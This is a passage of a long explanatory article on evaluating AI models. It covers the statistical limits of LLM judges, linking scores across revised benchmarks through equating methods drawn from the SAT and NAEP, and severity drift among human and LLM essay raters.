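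Both judges would look respectable by the usual standard, the rate at which a judge's verdicts agree with the truth. A judge with agreement rate r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. It could overstate one model and understate another, so its ranking is guaranteed only when two models are more than 2(1 − r) apart. At 85 percent agreement, that is 30 points. To guarantee the order of two models one or two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99 percent for each model. These are worst cases, and many judges will do better, but the agreement rate alone can't show which ones.

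### Why correction saves so little

A developer who knows a judge is biased can try to estimate the bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of a model's answers in a sample of 10,000. On another 200 answers, also graded by experts, the judge accepts 91 percent and the experts accept 84 percent. The judge's acceptance rate is apparently 7 points too high, so the corrected score is 83 percent. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The result is right on average, but the 7-point correction comes from only 200 answers, and grading another million with the judge alone would not make that correction more precise.

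What the judge adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the experts' verdicts on individual answers. Dorner and colleagues show that it can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

and that no other unbiased method can beat this limit. They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50 percent but no higher than the share of answers the model gets right. The factor is then at most 2. In other words, a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

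The reason is that a strong model makes few mistakes, and a weaker judge's false alarms outnumber them. If a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and a judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly, then at best the judge catches all five mistakes and wrongly rejects ten correct answers. Two thirds of the answers it rejects are then correct. In this case, 100 expert labels plus the judge are worth about 142 expert labels alone. For models A and B above, the same calculation gives 101, so the judge adds almost nothing.

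The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the experts grade correctly, that the developer chooses the answers for expert grading at random, and that judging is about as hard as doing the task. The first assumption matters least. When Dorner and colleagues let the judge give a probability instead of a verdict, the judge was more useful, but a similar limit still applied to prediction-powered inference.

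In their experiments, the possible gain was usually below the theoretical maximum. With plain verdicts, the gain on MMLU exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the gain also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, but not for models that were stronger than the judge or only slightly weaker. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert preferences, GPT-4 nearly doubled the value of the labels for some models but never fully doubled it. All these models are old now, but the limit is a mathematical result that depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

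The limit doesn't apply when the judge is clearly better than the model it grades. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, for example, the possible factor rises from 2 to 8. This helps a company that grades a small, cheap model with a large one, but the best model available has no better model to grade it.

Developers of the best models need tasks that are easier to check than to do. A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem, only decide whether two answers agree. Its ceiling then depends largely on the reference answers, so wrong keys become a problem again. Tools can also help, since a judge that can run a program doesn't have to predict what it will do. Neither helps much with a long strategy document or legal advice, where finding a subtle error may take as much knowledge as writing the text.

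### Judges trained on older answers

Many developers train a judge on answers from the models they have at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges grade answers from stronger models. Using olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions, they sorted models into a weaker group, which solved about 25 percent of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved about 45 percent. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, both written by the same model so that the judge couldn't rely on differences in style. The judge had to pick the correct answer in both orders, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

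Three language models were each trained as judges with three methods, on about 70,000 pairs from the weaker group. On problems they hadn't seen in training, all nine judges were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training judges on the stronger group's answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on the weaker group's answers changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

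Outdated training explains only part of the drop. Even before any training as judges, the same three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the stronger group's answers. Item selection may have contributed, because a problem was usable only if a model had answered it both correctly and incorrectly. Stronger models would solve some of the easier problems every time, so those problems would be excluded and the remaining set would be harder. The retraining gains are better evidence that a judge needs recent answers to learn from, because they come from comparing judges on identical items.

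Even after retraining, the best judge was right on only 71 percent of the stronger group's pairs. It reached 81 percent on new answers to problems from its training set, so fresh questions can lower a trained judge's accuracy as well as the scores of the model it grades. A developer who replaces leaked questions should therefore check the judge again. The study covers only mathematics, judges with at most 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a single step from weaker to stronger models. Larger judges may lose less accuracy, and results may be quite different for essays or advice.

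### Agreement that overstates validity

Developers usually justify a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. This figure can rise simply because the models being graded improve. If 90 percent of answers deserve a pass, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90 percent of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

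It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that does no better than chance, such as the one that passes everything.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 judges from nine providers across about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts on 79 to 85 percent of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If a third of verdicts matched by chance, as the paper suggests, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. However, the percentages exclude comparisons that the experts called ties, while the kappas apparently include them. At the same rate of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65 percent agreement with ties included. Much of the gap may therefore come from judges picking a winner where experts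 see a tie. This would matter more as the leading models become harder to tell apart.

The choice of benchmark also affected the judges' spread and ranking. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so differences that MT-Bench had compressed became obvious. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the judges on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench. Preferring the answers that people like is evidently a different skill from recognising the correct one, so a developer who grades factual work needs evidence that the grader can recognise correct answers.

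Repeating the measurements would not have exposed the weakest judges. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts from run to run (a reliability of 0.992), yet it had the strongest bias of all 21 judges toward answers in a particular position in the prompt. Its bias measured 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 0.5 (always choosing the same position). Norman and colleagues switched off the extended reasoning that several of the newer models normally use, so those judges might do better in practice.

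The human labels behind such comparisons are also easier to match than they seem. Chen and colleagues, who found that judges missed most changes of substance in edited scientific claims, also tried to predict the labels in several public collections from surface features such as length and formatting. Their program matched 67 percent of MT-Bench's human votes without assessing what the answers said. A judge with 85 percent agreement should therefore be compared with a baseline of roughly 67 percent, not 50 percent.

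At the same setting as before, their judges noticed 38 percent of edits that widened a claim, for instance from one river basin to all of them, but only 26 percent of edits that made a claim more confident. Human annotators recognised both kinds about equally reliably. The judges noticed 21 percent of deleted hedges such as "may". The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56 percent of all the changes and the worst caught 9 percent. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well notice more. But judges like these will often give the same score to two good answers that differ mainly in whether they claim slightly too much.

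### Measuring a judge at each level of strength

A check of a judge covers only the kinds of answers in the sample. MT-Bench dates from 2023 and contains answers from six models, so agreement on it is weak evidence about answers from late-2026 models. A developer should measure a judge's accuracy separately for weak, middling and strong models, using the actual evaluation's questions and instructions. The table gives invented results for one judge.

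| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers really correct | 40% | 70% | 92% |
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 92% | 86% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Agreement with experts | 92% | 88% | 83% |
| Judge's score for the model | 44% | 70% | 83% |
| Most the judge can multiply expert labels by | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.07 |

The judge shrinks the strong model's 22-point lead over the middling one to 13 points, even though its agreement averaged over the three models is 88 percent, which many developers would accept. Because the judge is also less accurate than the strong model, the limit of two applies, and the last row shows that the actual benefit is far smaller. The judge is useful for the weak model but has reached its ceiling with the strong one.

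Experts should spend most of their effort on answers from the strongest models. At least two experts should grade each answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it or what the judge decided. They need time and tools to check the work, because their mistakes set a ceiling just as errors in an answer key do. If they often disagree about the strong model's answers and can't resolve the disagreement, there is no standard for testing the judge.

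The strong model's mistakes are the hardest to measure because there are so few of them. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, a sample of 200 expert-labeled answers will include about ten wrong ones. A judge that rejects seven of those ten could have a true rejection rate for wrong answers anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The developer can find more mistakes by sending experts a larger share of the answers that the judge rejects or that several judges disagree about. The developer must then give those answers less weight when calculating the rate, because the sample overrepresents them. The developer can also insert known errors into correct answers, much as Chen and colleagues edited claims, though planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a strong model makes.

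To check a judge that gives ratings, the developer compares its average rating with the experts' average for each model. Suppose experts rate the company assistant's answers at 6.9 in March and 8.1 in September, while the judge's averages are 6.8 and 7.4. The judge rated the March version almost exactly as the experts did but missed half of the improvement. The company should repeat this comparison whenever a clearly stronger model arrives or the judge's version changes. If the judge falls short, the company should give it reference answers or better tools, or replace it with a stronger judge. Until one of these closes the gap, experts have to grade the best models.

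## Replacing a test without losing the scale

When models reach a benchmark's ceiling, it needs a harder replacement, but scores on the new benchmark can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. If one model scored 80 percent on the old benchmark and its successor scores 65 percent on the new one, nobody can tell from those two figures which model is better. Exam boards face the same problem because they write a new version, or form, of an exam for nearly every sitting. They solve it by equating, which converts scores on the new form to the scale of the old one.

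### Estimating a conversion

The most direct design gives both forms to the same people, half of them in the reverse order to balance out practice. Linear equating then treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations (SD) from their means:

equivalent old score = old mean + (old SD / new SD) × (new score − new mean)

Suppose the group averages 60 on the old form with a standard deviation of 10, and 52 on the new form with a standard deviation of 12. A score of 64 on the new form is one standard deviation above the mean, so it corresponds to 60 + 10 = 70 on the old form.

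The formula also works in reverse, turning 70 on the old form back into 64 on the new one. A regression line doesn't, because it pulls every prediction toward the average. If scores on the two forms correlated at 0.9, regression would convert 64 on the new form to 69 on the old one, but would convert that 69 back to only about 62.

Exam boards can rarely ask the same people to sit both forms. Usually last year's pupils took the old form and this year's pupils take the new one, and the two groups may differ in ability. The forms therefore need an anchor set, a group of questions that appears in both. Suppose the means and standard deviations above come from two different years. Last year's pupils averaged 12 points on the anchor questions and this year's averaged 13, with a standard deviation of 4 in both years. This year's pupils are a quarter of a standard deviation better, so they would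 have averaged about 62.5 on the old form. A 52 on the new form then equals 62.5 on the old form instead of 60, and a 64 equals 72.5 instead of 70.

The anchor questions should resemble the whole exam in content and difficulty, and the board has to remove any whose difficulty has drifted. It can check the conversion by repeating it with half of the anchor questions, or separately for boys and girls. If the results disagree by more than chance would explain, the conversion isn't safe to use for everyone.

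Every conversion also has a sampling error, which the board should report. If 500 people take both forms and their scores correlate at 0.9, the converted score of 70 has a standard error of about 0.3 points, assuming bell-shaped distributions. If the board instead splits 1,000 people at random between the forms, the standard error is about 0.8 points. Both errors are about twice as large at three standard deviations above the mean, where the board has few scores.

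### Curved conversions

Linear equating assumes that the two sets of scores differ only in their mean and spread. This fails if, for example, many people reach the ceiling of the old form and few reach the ceiling of the new one. Equipercentile equating drops the assumption and matches scores with the same percentile. If 84 percent of the group score below 64 on the new form and 84 percent score below 72 on the old one, then 64 converts to 72. Doing this for every score produces a curve. The method needs many test takers because only a handful of people determine each point at the extremes. Statisticians usually smooth the two distributions before matching scores.

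Item response theory links two tests through their questions instead of their total scores. Software that fits a Rasch model often sets zero at the average ability of the people it analyses, so separate analyses of two years have different zeros. The statistician uses the anchor questions, which appear on both tests, to measure the difference. If their average difficulty is −0.2 in the old analysis and 0.3 in the new one, the new group is on average half a unit weaker, and the statistician subtracts 0.5 from every ability and difficulty in the new analysis.

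Statisticians can also analyse both years' results together, which puts them on one scale in a single step. *Robust IRT Scaling* (2021) considers this option for an exam that had replaced 25 multiple-choice case studies with 10 that award partial credit. Earlier research had found joint analysis more accurate when the data fit the model, but less robust when the test measures more than one ability, as can happen when the question type changes.

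*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) keeps the analyses separate and links them through anchors. It repeats the linking for many plausible sets of question difficulties, so the final results include the link's uncertainty. The anchors only have to be stable as a group, so one question can become easier if another becomes harder by the same amount.

### When no conversion is valid

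Equating two tests is only meaningful if they measure the same thing, although the arithmetic works on any two sets of numbers, even spelling scores and race times. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) gives an example from the SAT, the US college admissions test. In April 1942, its statisticians set the scale for the maths section by linking it to the verbal section. Such a link depends on who takes the test, and a later study found that it differed between men and women.

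Two tests of the same school subject can also differ too much for a single conversion to link their scores. The federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has long had two versions, one that its designers update and one that they keep the same to measure trends. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, compares their science results from 1996. Among 13-year-olds on the trend version, the median boy led the median girl by 0.34 units, where a unit is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Among eighth graders on the updated version, the lead was 0.13 units. No single conversion could reproduce both gaps. Kolen suspects that the trend version's heavier use of multiple-choice questions is partly responsible, though it may also matter that the trend version sampled pupils by age and the updated version by grade.

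Converting a score to another test's scale doesn't make it more precise. A score from a 20-question quiz is still a rough measurement when it is reported on the scale of a 100-question exam.

If the content has changed too much, the honest course is to start a new scale and say so. The College Board, which owns the SAT, developed new scales from a large study in December 2014 when it redesigned the test, according to its *Scaling for the SAT Suite of Assessments* (2017). Insisting on an old scale also has risks. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) warns that a test with an outdated definition of its subject can miss progress that a newer definition would detect. A benchmark of exam questions can likewise miss progress once developers mainly want to know how well models carry out long tasks with tools.

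### The SAT gets a new average

From 1926 to 1939, the SAT's statisticians set the average to 500 at every sitting. Nobody could compare scores across years, and a student who took the test with stronger candidates got a lower score for the same work. In the early 1940s, the statisticians began equating each new form of the test to earlier ones, so a score kept its meaning from year to year. The reference group was 10,654 students who took the test in April 1941.

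This allowed people to see that scores were falling. Between about 1963 and 1980, the verbal average dropped from about 475 to 425. Under the earlier practice, the average would have been 500 every year. But by 1990, many people wrongly believed that the average was 500 on both sections, when it was 422 on the verbal section and 475 in maths.

The scale also had a problem at the top. On many verbal forms, a perfect paper equated to only 760, 770 or 780, but the College Board's policy was to award 800. Leaving out one of the 85 questions could therefore lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points.

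In April 1995 the College Board replaced the scales, a change it called recentering. The statisticians used the scores of 1,052,000 students due to graduate in 1990, who had taken 35 different forms. Equating had already put these scores on one scale. The statisticians converted each percentile to the matching point on a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 110. They chose 110 instead of the traditional 100 so that the best papers would reach 800 without having their scores artificially raised. Dorans lists some of the equivalent old and new scores.

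| Position among the 1990 students | Verbal, old scale | Verbal, new scale | Maths, old scale | Maths, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 690 | 760 | 750 | 750 |
| Top 10% | 570 | 640 | 650 | 640 |
| Top 25% | 500 | 570 | 560 | 570 |
| Median | 420 | 500 | 470 | 500 |
| Bottom 25% | 340 | 420 | 380 | 430 |
| Bottom 10% | 280 | 360 | 310 | 360 |

Verbal scores rose by 70 or 80 points across almost the whole scale, so a straight line describes the verbal conversion well. The maths conversion is a curve that adds 50 points near the bottom and subtracts 10 near the top.

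Recentering was a re-norming because it changed the group that defined the average. Old and new scores remained comparable because the College Board published conversion tables. A college that had required a verbal score of 500 could look up the new equivalent, 570, and keep its standard. Leaving the requirement at 500 would have lowered the standard considerably.

The new scale also changed how students compared their own two scores. On the old scales, the median woman scored 40 points higher in maths than on the verbal section, while on the new ones she scored 20 points lower in maths. Her rank among all students did not change. Dorans argues that neither scale is the true one and that people should ask which is more useful. Many accused the College Board of making the test easier. Both scales ran from 200 to 800, so the College Board marked new scores with an R until 2001 to prevent confusion.

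Equating each form to an earlier one lets errors accumulate along the chain. If each link adds an independent error of 0.3 points, 16 links add 1.2 points, and errors in the same direction add up faster. Liu, Curley and Low (2009), in *A Scale Drift Study*, checked for this by giving students in 2005 both a 1994 form and a 2001 form. The verbal scale had drifted upward since 1994, and the maths scale had drifted downward by a similar amount. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, repeated the check with forms from 2005 and 2010 and found a moderate upward drift at most. Benchmark developers who keep old versions can run the same check.

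### The reading decline of 1986

Between 1984 and 1986, NAEP reading scores fell steeply among American 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. The 17-year-olds' drop was equivalent to about two years of learning. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's director found this unbelievable. Other test publishers and state officials had seen no similar drop in their own results.

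The investigators considered causes ranging from the statistics to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. A government panel pointed to changes in how NAEP gave the test, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*. Pupils took it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and answered more questions about their background. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the decline was real and that less phonics teaching might have contributed to it. The other members replied that curricula don't change that fast.

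In 1988, NAEP settled most of the question of whether children's reading had really declined between 1984 and 1986. It gave both years' versions of the test to a new sample of pupils, a method it calls a bridge study. Because all the pupils came from the same year, a difference between the versions could not reflect a change in how well children read. In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded that the decline had probably appeared because pupils saw the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick (1992) later attributed part of it to changes in question order.

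Some of the decline was real. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that a slight drop remained at all three ages, followed by a recovery in 1988, and that the researchers admitted they didn't fully understand it. They summed up their advice as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after the questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

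NAEP had used the same anchor questions in both years, but keeping the wording the same did not keep them equally hard. NAEP's *Context Effects* concludes that changes in context or time pressure can add unacceptably large errors when the trend is small. After 1986, NAEP therefore used the same booklets and procedures for its trend version every time. Events outside the test can still change a question's difficulty. Kolen mentions a science question about acid rain that became easier, presumably because the subject was in the news.

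For an AI benchmark, the context includes the instructions, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the time limit and the tools a model may use. A developer who wants to change several of these should first run the old and new versions on the same models.

### Percentages from two versions

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of about 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, later released HLE-Diamond, a refined version of 1,000 questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2 percent with tools on the original benchmark. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. The two scores can't be compared directly because the models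 answered different sets of questions.

Revising a benchmark can raise or lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. A model that gets credit for 1,750 of 2,500 questions scores 70 percent. If the revisers remove 250 questions with wrong answer keys, none of which the model got credit for, its score rises to 78 percent. If they instead remove 250 easy questions that it answered correctly, its score falls to 67 percent.

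A fixed correction, such as adding ten points to every score on the harder version, wouldn't work either. If every question on one version is one unit harder on a Rasch scale, a model that scores 50 percent on the easier version scores 27 percent on the harder one, while a model that scores 90 percent scores 77 and one that scores 98 percent scores 95. The conversion has to be a curve, and estimating it requires results for the same models on both versions. When the new version reuses old questions unchanged, a developer who has saved the models' answers can compute both scores without running anything again.

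In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, released a second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard that replaced all six benchmarks with six others. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) analysed the two versions separately and compared the published averages across benchmarks with scores from psychometric models. Psychometric models can give more weight to the questions that measure ability best, but analysing the versions separately still leaves each with its own zero and unit.

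If the second leaderboard had kept a few hundred questions from the first, with the same prompts and scoring, they could have served as an anchor set to link the two. Similar questions aren't enough because their difficulty may differ. For example, MMLU-Pro, one of the new benchmarks, reuses many questions from the old benchmark MMLU but offers up to ten possible answers instead of four, which makes them harder.

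The anchors also have to be hard enough to distinguish between the strongest models, which are usually the ones people want to compare. *Lost in Benchmarks?* estimated that the difficulty of questions in 11 common benchmarks rarely exceeds 1.0, while the best models tested had abilities well above 3.0. Anchors that easy would provide little information about the strongest models.

A developer with good anchors can use fixed-parameter calibration to add new questions to the old scale. The developer holds the anchors' difficulties at their old values, uses them to estimate each model's ability, and then estimates only the difficulties of the new questions. If models with an estimated ability of 1.5 get a new question right 38 percent of the time, the question's difficulty is about 2. Habba and colleagues (2026) use fixed-parameter calibration for AI benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues rely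 on the same principle when they attach generated questions to a fixed anchor set. Old results, including published ones, stay the same, but any error in the old difficulties carries over to the new questions.

### Joining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, puts models on one scale even though no single benchmark covers them all. It treats each benchmark much as item response theory treats a question:

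expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from the published results.

The method works because some models have taken both older and newer benchmarks. Suppose α is 1 for both benchmarks and the old one has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 88 percent on the old benchmark has a capability of 2. If that model scores 27 percent on a newer benchmark, the newer one has a difficulty of 3. A later model that scores 73 percent on the newer benchmark then has a capability of 4, although it never took the old one. An early model with a capability of 0 would score about 5 percent on the newer benchmark, so comparing it directly with the later model there would have revealed little about it.

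The formula doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are, so Epoch AI fixes both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. If their capabilities on the original scale were 1 and 2, a model at 2.5 would get 160. Although these numbers resemble IQs, they don't describe a position in any population, so 130 doesn't mean "better than 98 percent of models".

Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models but estimates everything else again when new results come in, so the scores of other old models can shift. A flaw in one benchmark can also distort the estimates for the benchmarks and models linked to it. If the old benchmark's answer key in the example were wrong on 5 percent of questions, the first model's 88 percent would correspond to a capability of about 2.5 instead of 2. The estimates of the newer benchmark's difficulty and the later model's capability would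 then also be half a unit too low.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. If newer benchmarks mostly test programming and older ones mostly test general knowledge, a model trained heavily on programming will score higher on the index than its general knowledge justifies. A developer can check for this by estimating the index separately from programming and knowledge benchmarks and comparing how the models rank on each.

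### Retesting old models

AI developers have an advantage over exam boards in linking two versions of a test, because they can run both versions on old models they have saved. A saved model retains nothing from earlier runs unless the developer gives it a record of them, so there is no practice effect. The new version can also consist entirely of new questions, because the old models' scores on both versions provide the link.

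Li and colleagues calibrate large question banks in separate parts. Every model answers every question, so the same models link all the parts. They point out that people could rarely answer so many questions, so human testing has to depend on smaller and less reliable anchor sets.

Suppose a developer keeps 12 models that average 60 on the old benchmark and 52 on the new one, with standard deviations of 10 and 12. The linear formula again converts a new model's score of 64 to 70 on the old scale. If the two benchmarks correlate at 0.95 across unrelated models, the standard error of that conversion is roughly 1.3 points. A new model's score of 88 converts to 90, with a standard error of about 2.9. None of the 12 models is likely to have scored that high, so the developer would also be guessing that the relationship stays linear at that level.

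The 12 models should come from several labs and cover a wide range of ability, because models from the same family make the link less certain than the same number of unrelated models would. The developer can test the conversion by leaving out one model at a time, estimating the formula from the other 11, and predicting the missing model's old score. Large prediction errors for one family would suggest that the benchmarks don't measure the same ability for every kind of model.

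Old models used to link two tests must also score in the useful range of both. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reports that the best model at the time scored 8 percent on the full set. Models from that period would be a poor link between the exam and an even harder successor, because most would score close to zero on both.

Many old models are no longer available. Once a company withdraws a model that it offered only through its own servers, outsiders can no longer test it. Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose parameters are public, but the best of these are some months behind the leading models, so the links between the old and new tests are weakest at the top of the scale. Developers should run a new benchmark on the current models well before they retire the old one, and save the complete answers and the exact model versions.

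Even a preserved model can perform differently if the test conditions have changed. A model with web access may find an answer on a page that didn't exist when it first took the test. New software for running agents may suit recent models but confuse older ones, which lowers the older models' scores for reasons that have little to do with task difficulty. The developer can detect such changes by rerunning the old models on the old benchmark under the new conditions. If the scores match the original ones, the conditions probably made little difference. If they don't, the developer should find the cause before using those models to link the two benchmarks. If the benchmarks use different LLM judges, the developer also has to calibrate one judge to the other.

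## Replacing a grader without losing the scale

A new LLM judge can change every score on a benchmark even when the questions and answers stay the same. Testing programmes have long had a similar problem with essays, because the markers change from one sitting to the next.

### Severe and lenient raters

Some raters consistently give lower scores than others for the same work. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that the raters of a German language test differed strongly in severity, although their ratings were fairly consistent overall. A candidate's score therefore depends partly on who marks the work, which the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) calls "luck of the draw".

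Programmes usually train their raters and then report how well the raters agree. But a correlation between two raters' scores can't show whether one is harsher than the other. If one gives every essay ten points less, their scores still correlate perfectly. Raters can also agree closely because they share a bias, as Niu, Bradley and colleagues note in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*.

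The many-facet Rasch model measures severity directly. It extends the Rasch model to ratings and gives each rater a term of their own:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the chance that the rater gives a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of a score of k − 1. B is the writer's ability, D the difficulty of the task, C the rater's severity, and Fₖ the difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to k. For a writer of ability 1 on a task where D and Fₖ are both 0, the right-hand side is 1.5 with a lenient rater (C = −0.5), so the higher score is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as the lower one. With a severe rater (C = 1), the two scores are equally likely. Once a programme has estimated each rater's severity, it can calculate the score every writer would have received from an average rater.

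This succeeds only if the raters' work overlaps. If two panels mark separate piles of essays and one gives lower scores, its raters may be more severe or the writers it marked may be weaker. Like the simpler Rasch model, this one needs a fixed zero, which many analyses set at the average rater's severity. If all the raters then become more severe together, the results will look as if the writers had got worse.

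### Rescoring last year's papers

To detect such a change, programmes have current raters mark a sample of papers from an earlier sitting, a method called trend scoring. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, studied it on a licensing test for new teachers and other educators. The test has 80 multiple-choice questions and seven questions with written answers, and the multiple-choice questions make up 70 percent of the score. They used two forms of the test that ETS had each given twice with the same questions. The new raters marked written answers from about 500 earlier test takers per form, mixed in with the new answers.

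| Average score | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test takers, original raters | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Earlier test takers, new raters | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| New test takers, new raters | 83.8 | 82.9 |

On form A, stricter marking accounts for more than half of the apparent 1.4-point drop from the earlier test takers to the new ones. On form B, more lenient marking accounts for nearly half of an apparent 1.7-point gain. Without rescoring, the typical error in the converted scores was 0.91 points on form A and 0.75 on form B. The programme considers an error of half a point large because it tends to change the reported score. Linking the two sittings through the multiple-choice questions alone also left errors above half a point. Having one person rescore each answer worked nearly as well as having two.

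These shifts changed few pass or fail decisions. At the most common cutoff, 97 or 98 percent of decisions would have been the same without rescoring, though Liao and colleagues warn that several shifts in the same direction could add up. But Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay marking became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, with a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

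Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of essays to rescore can make raters seem to have changed when they haven't. Suppose raters passed 900 of 1,000 essays and failed 100. A second group of equally severe raters might pass 45 of the failed essays and fail 45 of the passed ones, leaving the total at 900. Now suppose the programme has the second group rescore only 100 of the passed essays and all 100 failed ones, to make sure the sample includes enough weak essays. They pass 45 of the failed essays and fail 5 of the passed ones, so the number of passes in the sample rises from 100 to 140, although the second group is no more lenient than the first.

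The remedy is to compare essays that received the same original score. If second raters in the original year passed 45 percent of the essays that first raters had failed, and this year's raters also pass 45 percent of them, there is no sign of drift. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when one automatic scoring program replaces another. A developer who picks answers by the old judge's scores and regrades them with the new judge can make the same mistake.

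*Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated whether e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program, could serve as a fixed reference to keep human marking steady. A program can do this only while it stays the same, and LLM judges often change.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the methods of rater research to 12 LLM judges from four providers. The main set was 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. A second set had 1,400 essays in English, each scored by two trained raters. Every judge scored the Brazilian essays three times, and 11 did the same for the English ones.

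On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer choosing a judge by correlation would hardly have seen a difference between these two, even though their average scores were 219 points apart.

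The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters. This makes the zero point uncertain but doesn't affect the 219-point spread between judges. Unreliable human scores also lower the correlations, since no judge can agree closely with them. On the English essays, the best judges' scores correlated with one trained rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, while the other trained rater's scores correlated with the same rater's at 0.62 to 0.77.

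The trained raters also show how much people normally vary. Their averages differed by about 1 percent of the score range, while the judges' averages spread over 15 to 33 percent of it. These figures exaggerate the contrast because they compare the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people. The standard deviation of severity, a fairer measure, was 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the trained raters.

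Severity also depended on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese marking guide, the judges' order from lenient to severe hardly changed, but rewording an English guide changed it considerably. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate marks changed some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. A correction estimated for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

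A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four English essay sets, judges were relatively harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Where severity varies with quality, adding the same number of points to every score will overcorrect some essays and undercorrect others.

### What five version changes did

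The 12 judges included five pairs in which one model could replace the other. The table shows how each replacement changed the average score for the same Brazilian essays.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
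| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

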